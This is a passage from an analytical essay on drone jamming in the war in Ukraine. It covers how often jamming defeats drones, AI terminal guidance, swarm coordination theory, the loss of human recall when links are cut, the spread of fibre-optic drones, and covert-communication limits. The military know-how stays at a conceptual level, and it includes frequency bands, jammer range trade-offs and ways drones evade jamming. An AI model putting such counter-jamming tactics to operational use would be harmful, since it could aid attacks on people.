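| Brought down by Ukrainian jammers switched on without warning | About 3 |
| Lost to interference from another drone | At least 3 |
| Everything else, such as misses, crashes and flat batteries | About 10 |

The last row is simply the remainder, and assumes that the other categories don't overlap.

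Enemy jamming brought down 31 drones, some of which would have missed anyway. Of the 69 it didn't bring down, 43 (62%) hit their targets. If the other 31 would have hit at the same rate, jamming prevented about 19 of a possible 62 hits, a little under a third.

That estimate could be too high, because commanders sometimes insisted on flights into areas where jammers were almost certainly running. It could also be too low, because it leaves out flights that never started. Jajcay puts the success rate at 20 to 30% counting cancelled missions, which implies the team cancelled 43 to 115 missions for every hundred it flew. The reasons included interference, weather and technical faults. When Ukrainian jammers were on, the team sometimes couldn't take off for hours.

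These are one team's records from one part of the front, but larger figures are harder to interpret. RUSI's *Meatgrinder*, a 2023 study by a British defence think tank, reports that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month and that Russia had at least one major jamming system for every 10 km of front. It's tempting to read the first number as the result of the second. But the monthly losses cover all types of drone and all causes, and the scale of the war has changed since. Molloy says that Ukraine's monthly drone use rose from about 10,000 in 2024 to more than 200,000 in 2025. (The 2024 number looks too low, since CSIS says Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones that year, or about 165,000 a month.)

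A Ukrainian commander told Washington Monthly (2025) that an electronic warfare battalion had brought down 198 enemy drones in one night. The article doesn't give their type. In one interception it describes, the unit used the drone's own navigation signals against it. An attack on navigation can work even on a drone with no command link, so the 198 can't all count as evidence for cutting links.

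Jamming doesn't have to last long to be useful. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, studied some of Ukraine's more successful assault units. They jam aggressively just before and during an attack, which reduces the threat from drones and slows the enemy's targeting while soldiers cross open ground. It also makes their own drones hard to use, so they rely more on unguided artillery then. Two commanders estimated losses of 5 to 10% in successful attacks using the full method, against up to 50% in failed assaults without it. That difference can't be attributed to jamming, because the method also includes days of reconnaissance, mining and bombardment, and the comparison sets successes against failures. The example still shows how timing can favour jamming, since assault troops need protection only for a short, known period.

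### Why jammers don't stop everything

Jammers have to cover the frequencies that drones use. According to Molloy, FPV drones mostly used the 868 and 915 MHz bands in 2023. By 2025 they used frequencies from 300–400 MHz up to 1,200 MHz, and the jammers along the front left persistent gaps.

Covering a wider band costs range. If a jammer spreads its power $P$ evenly over a bandwidth $B$, the interference in any one channel at distance $d$ is proportional to

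$$\frac{P}{B\,d^2}.$$

A jammer covering 860 to 930 MHz spreads its power over 70 MHz, while one covering 300 to 1,200 MHz spreads it over 900 MHz. With the same total power, the second puts about a thirteenth as much into each channel, which cuts its range by a factor of $\sqrt{13}$, or about 3.6. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment. Widening the band by the same ratio would shrink a 300-metre radius to about 85 metres. Real jammers can lose less range by detecting a signal first and attacking only that channel.

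In *Eyewitness to war*, Schwennesen concludes that interference with control links hasn't disabled Ukraine's small-drone fleet, and considers the video link the more serious weakness. Without video, the pilot can't steer the drone, even if it still receives commands. But the pilot's video receiver may be 10 km from the target, too far for a small jammer on a tank to reach.

Drones also often fail when they aren't jammed. Army Technology, a trade publication, cites reports that fibre-optic drones, whose cables can't be jammed, miss as much as 80% of the time. So a low success rate in a heavily jammed area doesn't show how much the jamming contributed.

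### Guidance for the last kilometre

The most direct way to defeat a small jammer is to finish the flight without the radio link. A pilot flies the drone towards the target and selects it on the video. Software on the drone then tracks that patch of the image and steers towards it. Ukrainian soldiers call the simpler versions "pixel lock".

CSIS reports that one such system, ZIR, locks on from 1 km away, well outside the jammer's 300-metre radius. At 60 km/h, a drone crosses those last 300 metres in 18 seconds, so it needs onboard autonomy only for that long.

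CSIS's interviewees said that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from around 10–20% to 70–80%. Several of them, from different military organisations and companies, agreed on those figures, though some of the companies sell the equipment. CSIS describes the improvement as three to four times, which is right only if the rate started at 20%. From 10%, it would be seven to eight times. CSIS also says that hitting a target now takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. That roughly follows from the success rates (at 12%, a hit takes about eight attempts on average), so it probably isn't separate evidence.

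In August 2025, however, an experienced officer in a Ukrainian drone regiment told Watling that pilots would never use pixel lock while they still had video, because it caused "a massive reduction in effectiveness" against most targets. The exceptions were targets with a regular outline, such as air defence systems, other drones and jammer antennas.

The sources may disagree partly because they use different baselines. CSIS's baseline of 10–20% includes drones lost to jamming and drones flown by poor pilots. Watling's officer compared the software with a skilled pilot who has a working video link. The software could easily be worse than a good pilot and much better than a pilot whose screen has gone blank. The size of the gap still matters a lot to anyone deciding whether to jam.

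Suppose Jajcay's team had fitted guidance that took over whenever enemy jamming cut the link. If it hit one time in five (an invented, pessimistic figure), 6 of the 31 jammed flights would have succeeded, raising the total from 43 to 49. Jamming would still have prevented 13 of the 62 hits expected without it. At a hit rate of 75%, the middle of CSIS's range, 23 of the jammed flights would have succeeded, for a total of 66, more than the 62 the pilots would have managed without jamming.

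Trench Art, an outlet covering the war, reports that Ukraine has since adopted AI guidance on a large scale, for FPV drones in 2025 and for longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026, and that this largely solved the problem Jajcay described. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) also says that AI guidance modules keep drones effective under jamming, but that military AI in Ukraine still mostly works with a human in the loop. Fibre-optic drones avoid the problem in another way, and Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, calls them a staple weapon on both sides.

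So by late 2026, a jammer that only protects the last few hundred metres is a poor defence against the newer drones. Jamming further out can still work, because in the usual design a pilot has to find the target before the software can follow it. The defender has to break the link before lock-on, which happens at 1 km or, in the best conditions CSIS reports, 2 km. By the formula above, extending a jammer's range from 300 metres to 1 km takes about 11 times the power, and to 2 km about 44 times.

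Drones that fly the whole way without a pilot do less well. Watling describes "powered bombs", which navigate by terrain, cameras, inertial sensors or satellite signals, or home in on a target's transmissions. Ukrainian units generally think these have a low success rate and are easy to intercept, but still find them useful in large numbers, partly because firing them at a valuable target makes the enemy reveal its air defences. They are probably the closest thing in the war to machines that have permanently lost their link, and they support the case for cutting because, although they remain dangerous, their owner needs many more of them.

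### Working together without talking

*Breaking the Shield* (Kallenborn and Plichta, 2024) defines a drone swarm as several drones with integrated communications, rather than just a large number of drones. By that definition, drones are no longer a swarm once the links between them are cut. But they can still coordinate to some extent if they follow a plan, watch each other or react to traces that others leave behind.

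Drones can follow a plan made before launch with only a clock and a map. Ten drones can take ten routes to the same refinery and arrive in the same minute without exchanging a message, much as the Japanese carriers crossed the Pacific in 1941. The plan can also assign each drone a different target, but it can't include anything that nobody knew before launch.

Machines can react to their neighbours' movements by watching them. *Vision-Based Drone Flocking in Outdoor Environments* (Schilling, Schiano and Floreano, 2021) describes outdoor flights of three quadcopters that had no special markings and did not communicate with each other. Each had cameras facing in every direction. A neural network detected the other drones in the images, and a tracker estimated their positions and velocities. A flocking algorithm then steered each drone to keep the group together without collisions. The drones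 coped with cluttered backgrounds and difficult light, but three is a very small flock, and staying in formation is much easier than deciding together what to attack.

Berlinger, Gauci and Nagpal (2021) came closer to the U-boats' problem in *Implicit Coordination for 3D Underwater Collective Behaviors in a Fish-Inspired Robot Swarm*. They put seven small robot fish, each with cameras and blue lights, in a tank and had them search for a red light. The robots spread out until one found it and flashed its own lights. The others saw the flashes and gathered round. Because the robots signalled with light instead of radio, a radio jammer wouldn't have stopped them, though muddy water might have. Anyone with a camera could also have seen which robot had found the red light.

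Coordination through traces is called stigmergy. Ants, for example, lay scent on the way back from food so that others can follow. Kallenborn and Plichta suggest that swarms could use "digital pheromones" in the same way. Whether this works under jamming depends on where the machines store the pheromones. They need a link to read entries in a shared online map, but not to detect a physical trace. A drone that finds its target already on fire can go on to the next one without being sent a message.

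None of this had produced a working swarm in Ukraine by the end of CSIS's study, which found only small-scale experiments and no swarms whose drones communicated, decided and adapted together. The lack of working swarms limits what jamming can currently take away from an army.

### Two robots and two woods

There is a mathematical theory of teams whose members each see part of the situation. Let $s$ be the true situation, $o_1$ and $o_2$ what two machines observe, and $R$ the score for the actions they take. A rule $\pi$ turns observations into actions. The best average scores with and without a link are

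$$V_{\text{linked}}=\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,\pi(o_1,o_2))\big],\qquad V_{\text{silent}}=\max_{\pi_1,\pi_2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,\pi_1(o_1),\pi_2(o_2))\big].$$

A link lets the machines choose both actions using both observations, whereas without it each machine must choose using only its own. The linked pair could ignore the link and do what the silent pair does, so $V_{\text{linked}}$ can't be lower than the silent pair's value, and the difference between the two values is how much the link helps. When the machines act repeatedly and the situation changes, the problem becomes a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP.

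Suppose two robots are looking for a vehicle hidden in one of two woods, A or B. Their briefing gives a 90% chance that it is in A. The first robot flies high and sees which wood the vehicle is in before choosing where to go. The second flies low and sees nothing until it arrives. Each has enough battery to visit one wood, and stopping the vehicle takes both robots.

With a link, the first robot tells the second where to go, and they always succeed. Without one, the second robot can only follow the briefing, so the pair succeeds when the vehicle is in A and fails when it is in B. If $p$ is the probability of A, the best silent plan succeeds with probability $\max(p,1-p)$, which here is 90%. Silence therefore lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points on average, and the entire loss comes from the one case in ten in which the vehicle is in B.

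Watching can recover part of the loss. If the second robot can see which way the first one turns with probability $v$, the pair's chance of success rises to

$$p+(1-p)\,v.$$

| | Linked | Silent | Silent, with a 60% chance of seeing the other robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle in A, as briefed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Vehicle in B | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Average when A is 90% likely | 100% | 90% | 96% |
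| Average when A is 50% likely | 100% | 50% | 80% |

If one robot could stop the vehicle alone, the link would be worthless, because the robots could agree beforehand to take one wood each. FPV drones attacking separate targets are in roughly this position, since each drone needs its pilot but has little use for the other drones.

If the defender cuts the link but leaves the vehicle in A, the robots still succeed, whereas if the defender then moves it to B, they fail unless the second robot happens to see the first one turn. The example also suggests that cutting links works best when the defender can change something else the machines rely on, such as the position of a target or the route to it. Jamming therefore protects a fixed target, such as a refinery, much less.

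Designers can prepare for surprises by giving the machines contingency plans, such as a place to meet if a vehicle isn't where it should be. But the number of cases grows quickly. Ten independent yes-or-no surprises make 1,024 combinations. Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that even for two machines, no method can solve every such planning problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. That result describes the worst case, and machines can be dangerous without a perfect plan. An adversary with a lot of computing power could also do most of the planning before launch.

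### Nobody left to call it off

The main objection to cutting the links is that people also use them to stop a machine. WhoWhatWhy, a news site, describes a test near Kyiv in which an operator locked a drone onto an old Lada. The drone took over and dived. Just before impact, the operator took back control and aborted the attack so the team could reuse the car. If someone had jammed the link during the dive, the Lada would probably have been destroyed.

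In war, jamming a drone's link can cut off an operator who might have noticed that a car was full of civilians. CSIS reports that Ukrainian operators can override autonomous functions and that people still decide whether to attack, but neither is possible with a drone that no longer receives commands. Mistakes also become easier to provoke. Kallenborn and Plichta imagine someone painting a tank on the side of a school bus to fool a drone that picks its targets without supervision, a trick that a person watching the video might notice.

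The longer a drone is in flight, the more time there is for events to give its operators a reason to recall it. At 150 km/h, a drone takes more than eight hours to fly 1,250 km. A government could agree to a ceasefire in that time but have no way to recall the drones it had already launched.

The harm from losing that control depends on the machine's link-loss behaviour. Jajcay's drones had almost none and fell when they lost the signal, sometimes with a live charge that could still hurt people underneath. Pilots who expected to lose contact near the ground would climb, point the drone at the target and let momentum carry it there. A drone that returns home is safer for people nearby, but its owner can send it out again. Kallenborn and Plichta note that jamming satellite navigation can trigger a return on some models but only makes others less accurate.

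Other drones keep flying when jammed. CSIS describes a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, VGI-9, with a "cruise control" mode that the pilot switches on when jamming begins. It holds the drone's height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area, where the pilot can take over again. If the link never returned, a drone flying at 60 km/h with ten minutes of battery left would travel another 10 km in a straight line and come down wherever the battery ran out.

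Suppose a hundred drones have locked on, and their operators would call off five of them after a last look. At Jajcay's 62% success rate for unjammed flights, the other 95 would make about 59 hits, none on a target the operators wanted to spare. The table shows the results if the defender cuts every link once the drones have locked on, using the same two guidance rates as before.

| What the drones do after losing the link | Hits | Hits on targets the operators would have spared |
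| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop or land without hitting anything | 0 | 0 |
| Carry on, hitting 20% of the time | 20 | 1 |
| Carry on, hitting 75% of the time | 75 | About 4 |

Jamming leaves the defender much better off in the first two cases. In the third, it increases the number of hits and removes the operators' chance to prevent the mistakes. These calculations leave out where the drones that miss come down.

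Recall protects the defender only when the operator might use it. An enemy pilot who has found the right target won't call off the attack, so the defender loses little by cutting that link. Recall is worth much more when the operator is a police force, a delivery company or an army trying to honour a truce. It has no value when a machine is acting on its own and nobody has the authority or the means to stop it, although cutting any link to remote computing might then disable the machine.

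Many countries require civilian drones to do something safe when they lose their link, but the builder of an attack drone can choose what it does. A defender can find out by jamming one and watching, or by examining a captured one. The finding applies to that version of the software, and the next drone may run a different one.

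## Whether jamming is what makes machines go silent

A builder whose drones keep losing their links will change the next version. Sometimes the change makes the drones quieter, but sometimes it makes them transmit more, and some drones were silent before anyone jammed them. The case against jamming assumes that the change makes drones quieter, so that jamming gradually takes away the defender's ability to detect them.

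### Three responses to a jammer

The simplest response to jamming is to transmit more, which makes a drone easier to find. Raising its power from 100 milliwatts to 1 watt lets a receiver in open country detect it from about 16 km instead of 5. Sending a short burst three times instead of once raises a poor scanner's chance of detecting it from 1.5% to 4.4%. But if the drone moves to a band the sensor doesn't cover, it will appear silent until somebody retunes the sensor, even though it is still transmitting.

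Builders can also add relays. In a mesh network every radio passes on messages for its neighbours, so a message can take another path when a jammer blocks one. *Про дрони та дронопорти* ("On drones and droneports"), published by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua in 2026, describes Russia using mesh networks to control long-range drones and to counter jamming. Short hops also need less power. By the free-space formula, splitting a 100 km path into four equal hops cuts the power needed for each hop to a sixteenth. But the path then has four transmitters instead of one, and any relay over the defender's territory may be close to the defender's sensors.

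Another response is to send shorter, weaker or less frequent signals, as German submarines did when they tested burst transmissions in 1944. The machine then sends less data, so this suits machines that need little supervision.

A machine can stop transmitting because a cable carries its link, because it doesn't need a link, or because its crew leaves it on the ground. When interference made Jajcay's team cancel missions, a Russian radio sensor would have picked up nothing from the team's drones, and this silence was good for the Russians because the drones weren't flying.

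| Response to jamming | What radio sensors can detect | Control left to the owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More power, repeats, relays | More than before | Full, if the signal gets through |
| Shorter, weaker or rarer signals | Less than before | Some, with less data |
| Fibre-optic cable | Nothing while the cable holds | Full |
| Onboard autonomy, no transmissions | Nothing | None, unless the machine still receives orders |
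| Staying on the ground | Nothing | No flight to control |

The cable is the worst of these for the defender, who can neither detect the link nor jam it.

### Reasons for silence that don't involve jamming

People also silence machines to avoid giving away a position, as the Japanese navy did before Pearl Harbor. Stracquadanio (2026) writes in *Frustrating Israel, fiber-optic killer drone technology has arrived in southern Lebanon* that launch sites and pilots are much harder to locate when drones use fibre, and that the groups flying them rely on this.

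This motive is often impossible to separate from jamming. In October 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group that tracks the fighting in Ukraine, reported that Russia had fitted most of its Supercam reconnaissance drones with receivers that detect the strong radio signals of Ukrainian interceptor drones. When a Supercam detects an interceptor, it dodges automatically and jams the interceptor's video. A Ukrainian engineer who replaced the interceptor's radio with a cable would prevent both that detection and the jamming, and nobody could say afterwards which problem had prompted the change.

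Distance can also make a machine silent. High-frequency radio signals travel roughly in straight lines, so the curve of the Earth eventually blocks them. For antennas at heights $h_1$ and $h_2$ in metres, the greatest distance in kilometres over smooth ground is about

$$d \approx 4.1\left(\sqrt{h_1}+\sqrt{h_2}\right).$$

With a 10-metre mast at the pilot's end, a drone flying at 1,000 metres has a direct radio link out to about 143 km. At 2 metres, the link reaches only about 19 km, or far less if there are hills and buildings. A drone 1,000 km away would have to fly at an altitude of nearly 60 km to have a direct link. Without relays, a satellite or a phone network, a drone on such a mission has to operate without a link whether or not anyone jams it.

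Short flights have the same line-of-sight problem. Militarnyi's *Russian troops used an “advanced” FPV drone* explains that pilots of ordinary FPV drones lose the signal in the last metres of a dive because the ground blocks it. A cable avoids this and gives a steady, high-quality picture, so a pilot might prefer one even where there are no jammers.

Saving power is a weaker motive for aircraft. A small quadcopter uses a couple of hundred watts to stay in the air and perhaps five to transmit video, so turning off the transmitter adds very little flying time. Saving power matters much more for machines that sit and wait, such as ground sensors. A sensor with a 100 watt-hour battery lasts 20 hours if it draws 5 watts all the time, but more than a year if it draws a hundredth of a watt between occasional messages.

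### Fibre-optic drones, from curiosity to standard equipment

In March 2024 Ukrainian soldiers found an intact Russian FPV drone with a 10 km coil of glass fibre. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert known as Flash, said he had never seen anything like it. The principle was old, since anti-tank missiles have long trailed control wires. Militarnyi reports that a fibre-optic drone had been proposed at a Ukrainian defence ministry hackathon that January, but got no support because the fibre seemed too likely to break.

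Russian fibre-optic drones began appearing in combat in late summer 2024, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine scrambles to counter new Russian fiber optic drone threat* (2024). That September, Ukrainian forces captured one that had reportedly flown 9 km (Army Recognition, *Ukrainian specialists capture new Russian fiber-optic controlled Vandal FPV drone*). Roche, in *‘A Revolution in Drone Warfare’*, connects the timing to jamming, writing that both armies invested heavily in electronic warfare in 2024 because of the growing drone threat, and that the new drones threatened to make that investment obsolete. Russia used them on a large scale in its counteroffensive in the Kursk region.

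The range of fibre-optic drones grew quickly. By August 2025, a Ukrainian operator quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia found Ukraine’s drone weakness* put the usual range at 10 to 20 km and the longest flights at 32 km. By April 2026, the RUSI researcher Robert Tollast had told the news agency AP that some cables were as long as 50 km. In February 2026, a Russian fibre-optic drone reached Kharkiv, about 20 miles from the border, and hit a tree. The local outlet Gwara Media reports that prosecutors confirmed the attack.

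*20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. This is the best figure for how common they have become, but it covers only one force on one side. In autumn 2025, a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv reported that the Russians opposite it still flew mostly radio-controlled FPV drones because they lacked trained pilots, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Heavy jamming gives an army a reason to switch to cable, but the army still needs the people and parts to do so.

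Larger drones took longer to adopt fibre. Russia first put it on the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, in September 2025. It didn't catch on then, but on 19 November 2026 Beskrestnov reported that Russian forces were using the fibre-optic version more on several parts of the front. NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) gives its range as up to 30 km.

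Fibre's drawbacks are some of the best evidence that armies have a strong reason for using it, because they would presumably choose radio if it gave the same results. Roche reports that the spool and its canister can weigh up to 5 kg, which leaves less capacity for explosives, and that the fibre snaps easily in woodland. DroneXL (2026), a trade site, cites a Ukrainian operator who saw the price of a 50 km spool rise from $300 to about $2,500.

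Jamming achieved something even after the adversary adapted, because a drone flown by cable carries a smaller charge and costs more, which makes it a worse weapon than the same drone with a clear radio link. But it gives the pilot a much better picture, and the defender much less warning, than a radio drone under jamming. When jamming drives an adversary to cable, the defender loses the ability to detect the drones by their radio signals and still can't stop the adversary from using them.

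Even fibre-optic drones aren't always silent. The commander of a Ukrainian ground-robot company told Euromaidan Press that passing drones can cut the fibre, so most systems now carry a backup radio. If the backup transmits only after the cable breaks, the machine may become detectable just when its pilot is having trouble. Russian developers are also reportedly building fibre-optic drones that act as relays for other drones. If the relay controls the others by radio, the defender can still detect that part of the link.

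### Hezbollah's reasons for using cable

Hezbollah, the Iran-backed armed group in Lebanon, says it first used fibre-optic drones in the fighting with Israel that began on 2 March 2026. A military expert close to the group told Stracquadanio that the drones cost an estimated $300 to $400 each. The group seems to make them locally with 3D printers and civilian electronics.

An Israeli military official told AP that Hezbollah appeared to have turned to these drones because Israeli air defences were stopping its larger rockets, missiles and drones. On that account, jamming was not the main reason for the switch. Stracquadanio says that after the fall of the Assad government disrupted its supply line through Syria, Hezbollah wanted to evade electronic warfare and strike more precisely. All of these motives could be real, and nobody outside the group knows how much each one mattered.

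Analysts quoted by Stracquadanio think some of the know-how for fibre-optic drones may have passed from Russia to Iran and on to Hezbollah. Insurgents in Mali and Myanmar have reportedly used such drones too. So jamming in Ukraine may have led to silent drones in wars with much less jamming. The defender who did the jamming isn't harmed by this spread and so has no reason to take it into account.

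### Long-range drones that began to transmit

The Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia also builds under the name Geran, originally flew to fixed coordinates by satellite navigation, with no pilot and no need to transmit. It did not stay silent, which suggests that jamming does not push every drone towards silence.

The Institute for the Study of War reported in October 2025 that Russia had instead fitted some Shaheds with cameras, thermal imagers and radio modems, so that a person could steer them at moving targets. Russian footage from 1 October appeared to show one hitting a moving locomotive in northern Ukraine. Russia had also put cameras and modems on the Gerbera, a cheaper drone, for reconnaissance and probably to spot Ukrainian interceptors. Beskrestnov judged at the time that live control of Shaheds was still limited and had a range of about 200 km. Much of the institute's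 account relies on Russian military bloggers and manufacturers, who tend to exaggerate, but Ukrainian forces had found the equipment in drones they brought down.

Reports from autumn 2026 suggest that the change has continued. Herts (2026) writes in *Дрони стають мережею* ("Drones become a network") that Russian operators can now control Shahed-type drones live about 150 km from the nearest ground station. A direct link over that distance requires an altitude of about 1.1 km by the horizon formula, but relays would let the drones fly lower. NV's *Flash shows Mesh modems that could be used to build repeaters* (2026) covers the mesh equipment that may keep Shaheds in contact over Ukraine. Zayakin and Ryan X (2026) examined a Chinese mesh modem from a Gerbera in *China’s drone modem pipeline*. They posed as a Russian military supplier and found the manufacturer willing to sell.

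Under heavy jamming, Russia moved its short-range drones from radio to cable and its long-range drones from no link to radio. The drones' tasks explain this better than the jamming does. To hit a moving locomotive 150 km away, an operator has to see it and correct the drone's course, and no cable reaches that far. Jamming makes a radio link less reliable, but an army will still add one if an unreliable link is better than none. The radio link also gives Ukraine a signal to detect and a link to jam, neither of which the older Shaheds had.

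### How common silent drones are

People who sell radio detectors tend to think the threat from silent drones is exaggerated. In *The Reports of My Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated*, Adams calls it the "dark drone myth", arguing that the vast majority of recreational and commercial drones still use remote control and that autonomous features such as obstacle avoidance mostly assist pilots rather than replace them. The article gives no percentage, and Adams expects the radio-controlled share to fall. Adams spent 20 years at the FBI, including work in its counter-drone programme, but is now director of public safety at DroneShield, which sells equipment for detecting and jamming drones.

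Despite that commercial interest, the claim is probably right about civilian drones, whose owners have little reason to pay for a spool of glass fibre. It also doesn't conflict with the National Guard's 70%, because the two describe different drones. But a buyer would be wrong to treat the share of all drones that transmit as the share of attacks that a radio sensor will detect.

Suppose 10,000 drones fly over a city in a year and ten of them are attacks. Seven of the ten attackers use fibre, matching the National Guard's share, and every other drone transmits. A radio sensor that never missed a signal would detect 99.93% of the drones but only 30% of the attacks. A seller could truthfully advertise the 99.93% to a buyer who cared only about detecting attacks. The attackers' share of flights is invented, and attackers in a peaceful city may well use ordinary drones from a shop.

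Some machines, such as drones that use the phone network, transmit and still escape notice. A Russian blogger quoted by the Institute for the Study of War claimed that drones carrying smaller attack drones had flown with Ukrainian SIM cards. A count of silent drones leaves these out, although a sensor that looks for drone signals misses both kinds.

### The square-root law of hidden communication

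How quiet a machine has to be depends on how much it needs to send. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) proved a limit on how much a sender can transmit to a recipient before a careful listener notices. The listener only wants to know whether the sender is transmitting, and random noise affects what both the recipient and the listener receive. A channel use is an opportunity to send one value, and a channel 1 MHz wide offers about two million of them a second.

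The listener can make two mistakes: raising a false alarm, with probability $\alpha$, or missing a real transmission, with probability $\beta$. Pure guessing gives $\alpha+\beta=1$. The sender counts as hidden if

$$\alpha+\beta \ge 1-\epsilon$$

for some small $\epsilon$, meaning that the listener does hardly better than guessing.

Over $n$ channel uses the listener can average out the noise, and the random error in that average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. A signal of constant strength would eventually stand out, so its power has to shrink at the same rate. At very low power, the data carried by each use is proportional to the power. The total is therefore proportional to

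$$n\times\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}=\sqrt{n}.$$

Under the square-root law, a sender with 100 times as many channel uses can hide only 10 times as much data. If the sender keeps trying to exceed this limit, then as the number of channel uses grows, either the listener will almost certainly detect the transmission or the recipient won't be able to read the message reliably.

For example, on a 1 MHz channel where the listener and the recipient receive the signal equally well, and with $\epsilon$ set to 0.1, the bound used in the proof allows roughly 17,000 bits in an hour, or about 2 kilobytes. That is enough for a list of positions or some short orders. Live video takes around a million bits every second, so a drone that needs a pilot can't come close to hiding its signal from this listener, but an autonomous machine that checks in occasionally might.

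A sensor ten times closer to the machine receives 100 times the power, so by the same calculation the machine can send only a hundredth as much data undetected. A defender can therefore force a machine to be much quieter with many scattered sensors than with a single good receiver on a hill.

The law depends on several assumptions:

- The noise is Gaussian (it follows the bell curve) and its average power is constant.
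- The sender and recipient share a long enough secret in advance.
- The sender knows a minimum level for the listener's noise. Without that, the hidden data has to grow more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$.
- The listener doesn't jam.

*Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) found the same scaling with a different measure of detectability and for a wider class of channels, and worked out the exact constants. The survey *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) notes exceptions. In one kind of channel, the sender doesn't need a shared secret if the recipient receives the signal better than the listener does. Some channels that carry information in the timing of messages are not subject to the square-root limit.

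### How a jammer can hide a signal

Under jamming, the assumption of constant noise no longer holds. In *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer*, Sobers, Bash and colleagues (2016) added a jammer that doesn't know when the sender is transmitting and changes its power at random from one time slot to the next. They proved that the amount of data the sender can hide then grows in proportion to $n$ instead of $\sqrt{n}$.

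Suppose the jamming that reaches the listener varies evenly between 0 and 100 units of power, and the sender adds 1 unit when it transmits. A reading of 60 could be 60 units of jamming, or 59 units plus a signal. More averaging gives the listener a more precise total but doesn't reveal whether the total includes a signal. The listener can be sure only when the reading is below 1 or above 100, which happens about one time in a hundred.

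The next table compares the two results for $\epsilon=0.1$, with the listener and recipient again at equal distances. In the last column, the jamming is at full power at the recipient and much stronger than the ordinary noise.

| Channel uses | Hidden bits in steady noise | Hidden bits with a varying jammer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | About 200 | About 18,000 |
| 100 million | About 2,000 | About 1.8 million |

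In the main version of the theorem, the jammer helps the sender. But Sobers and colleagues point out that a defender's own jammer could have the same effect. It would reduce what the sender could transmit openly, but also make hidden transmissions harder for the defender to notice. The jammer wouldn't have to vary its power, because moving reflections can make the noise at the defender's receiver rise and fall. Defenders can avoid this if their jammer generates noise from a pattern they know, which they can then try to subtract from what they receive.

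The proof assumes that the sender and recipient share an unlimited secret and that the sender's time slots line up with the jammer's. Sobers and colleagues consider the timing assumption the most important to relax, because small timing errors might let the listener work out the noise level. The result also changes if the defender both listens and jams. *Covert Communication over Adversarially Jammed Channels* (2018) shows that such a defender can, in some conditions, force every scheme to be either detectable or unreliable.

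The theorems describe what an ideal sender could do. Ordinary drone radios are far louder than that, so the theorems don't show that drones on today's battlefields hide behind jamming. They still matter for interpreting silence, because if a defender turns on a jammer and the other side's transmissions seem to stop, some may have continued too quietly to detect over the jammer's noise.

### How much of the silence comes from jamming

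The share of silence that jamming causes is

$$F=\frac{s_1-s_0}{s_1},$$

where $s_1$ is the share of machines that are silent under jamming and $s_0$ the share that would be silent without it. For the National Guard, $s_1$ is at least 0.7, counting only fibre-optic drones. Nobody has measured $s_0$, because no army in this war has switched off its jammers to see what the other side does.

Using the 2023 share, which was close to zero, as $s_0$ would attribute to jamming the effects of everything else that has changed since, including longer cables and more experienced pilots. The earlier figure of a fifth is no better, because jamming was already heavy by then. If half of the pilots who now use fibre would have switched anyway, for the better picture or to avoid being located, $s_0$ would be 0.35 and jamming would account for half of the silence. If only one in seven would have switched anyway,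 jamming would account for about 86% of it.

The higher end seems more likely for short-range drones in Ukraine. Control by wire was decades old and had always offered a clearer picture and better concealment, yet fibre-optic drones spread only after both armies had invested heavily in jamming. People who build and fly them usually mention jamming first. The cable is also heavy, fragile and now expensive, so it is hard to believe that half of the pilots would have chosen it just for a clearer picture. Jamming therefore probably explains well over half of the silence there, although this estimate is a judgement.

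Jamming is one of several reasons Hezbollah's drones are silent, and the evidence doesn't support even a rough estimate of how much of the silence it explains. It probably explains almost none of the silence of long-range drones, which were silent at first because of distance and have since started to transmit despite the jamming.

People made all of these choices, and most wanted to keep steering their drones. An autonomous machine has no pilot, so a cable is of little use to it. It may lose so little by going silent that a small amount of jamming makes it do so, or it could be silent from the start. We can't tell from the Ukrainian figures which is more common.

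For a defender deciding whether to jam today, the adversary's likely response matters more than how much jamming caused past moves away from radio. An adversary that already has fibre-optic spools and trained pilots is unlikely to return to radio because one defender holds back, so listening instead of jamming would preserve little ability to detect its machines. Holding back preserves more against an adversary that still depends on radio but could switch, such as the Russian units near Kharkiv in autumn 2025, which were short of trained pilots.

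## How well other sensors find silent machines

A drone that stops transmitting still reflects radio waves, makes noise, gives off heat and has to run its motors to stay in the air. If sensors that detect these effects worked as well as radio detection, a defender who jammed an adversary into silence would lose little beyond the money spent on new equipment. Most tests of these sensors use drones with human pilots, but the sensors detect a drone's body rather than its radio link, so the results should also apply to an autonomous drone of the same build.

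### Why radar is harder than listening

An active radar transmits radio waves and picks up the echo. The waves spread out on the way to the drone, and the small part that the drone reflects spreads out again on the way back. A one-way signal weakens with the square of the distance, so the echo weakens with the fourth power:

$$P_r = \frac{P_t\,G^2\,\lambda^2\,\sigma}{(4\pi)^3\,d^4}$$

Here, one antenna with gain $G$ both transmits and receives, and the radar cross-section $\sigma$ expresses, as an area, how strongly the object reflects. A listening receiver must be four times as sensitive to double its range, while a radar needs 16 times the power.

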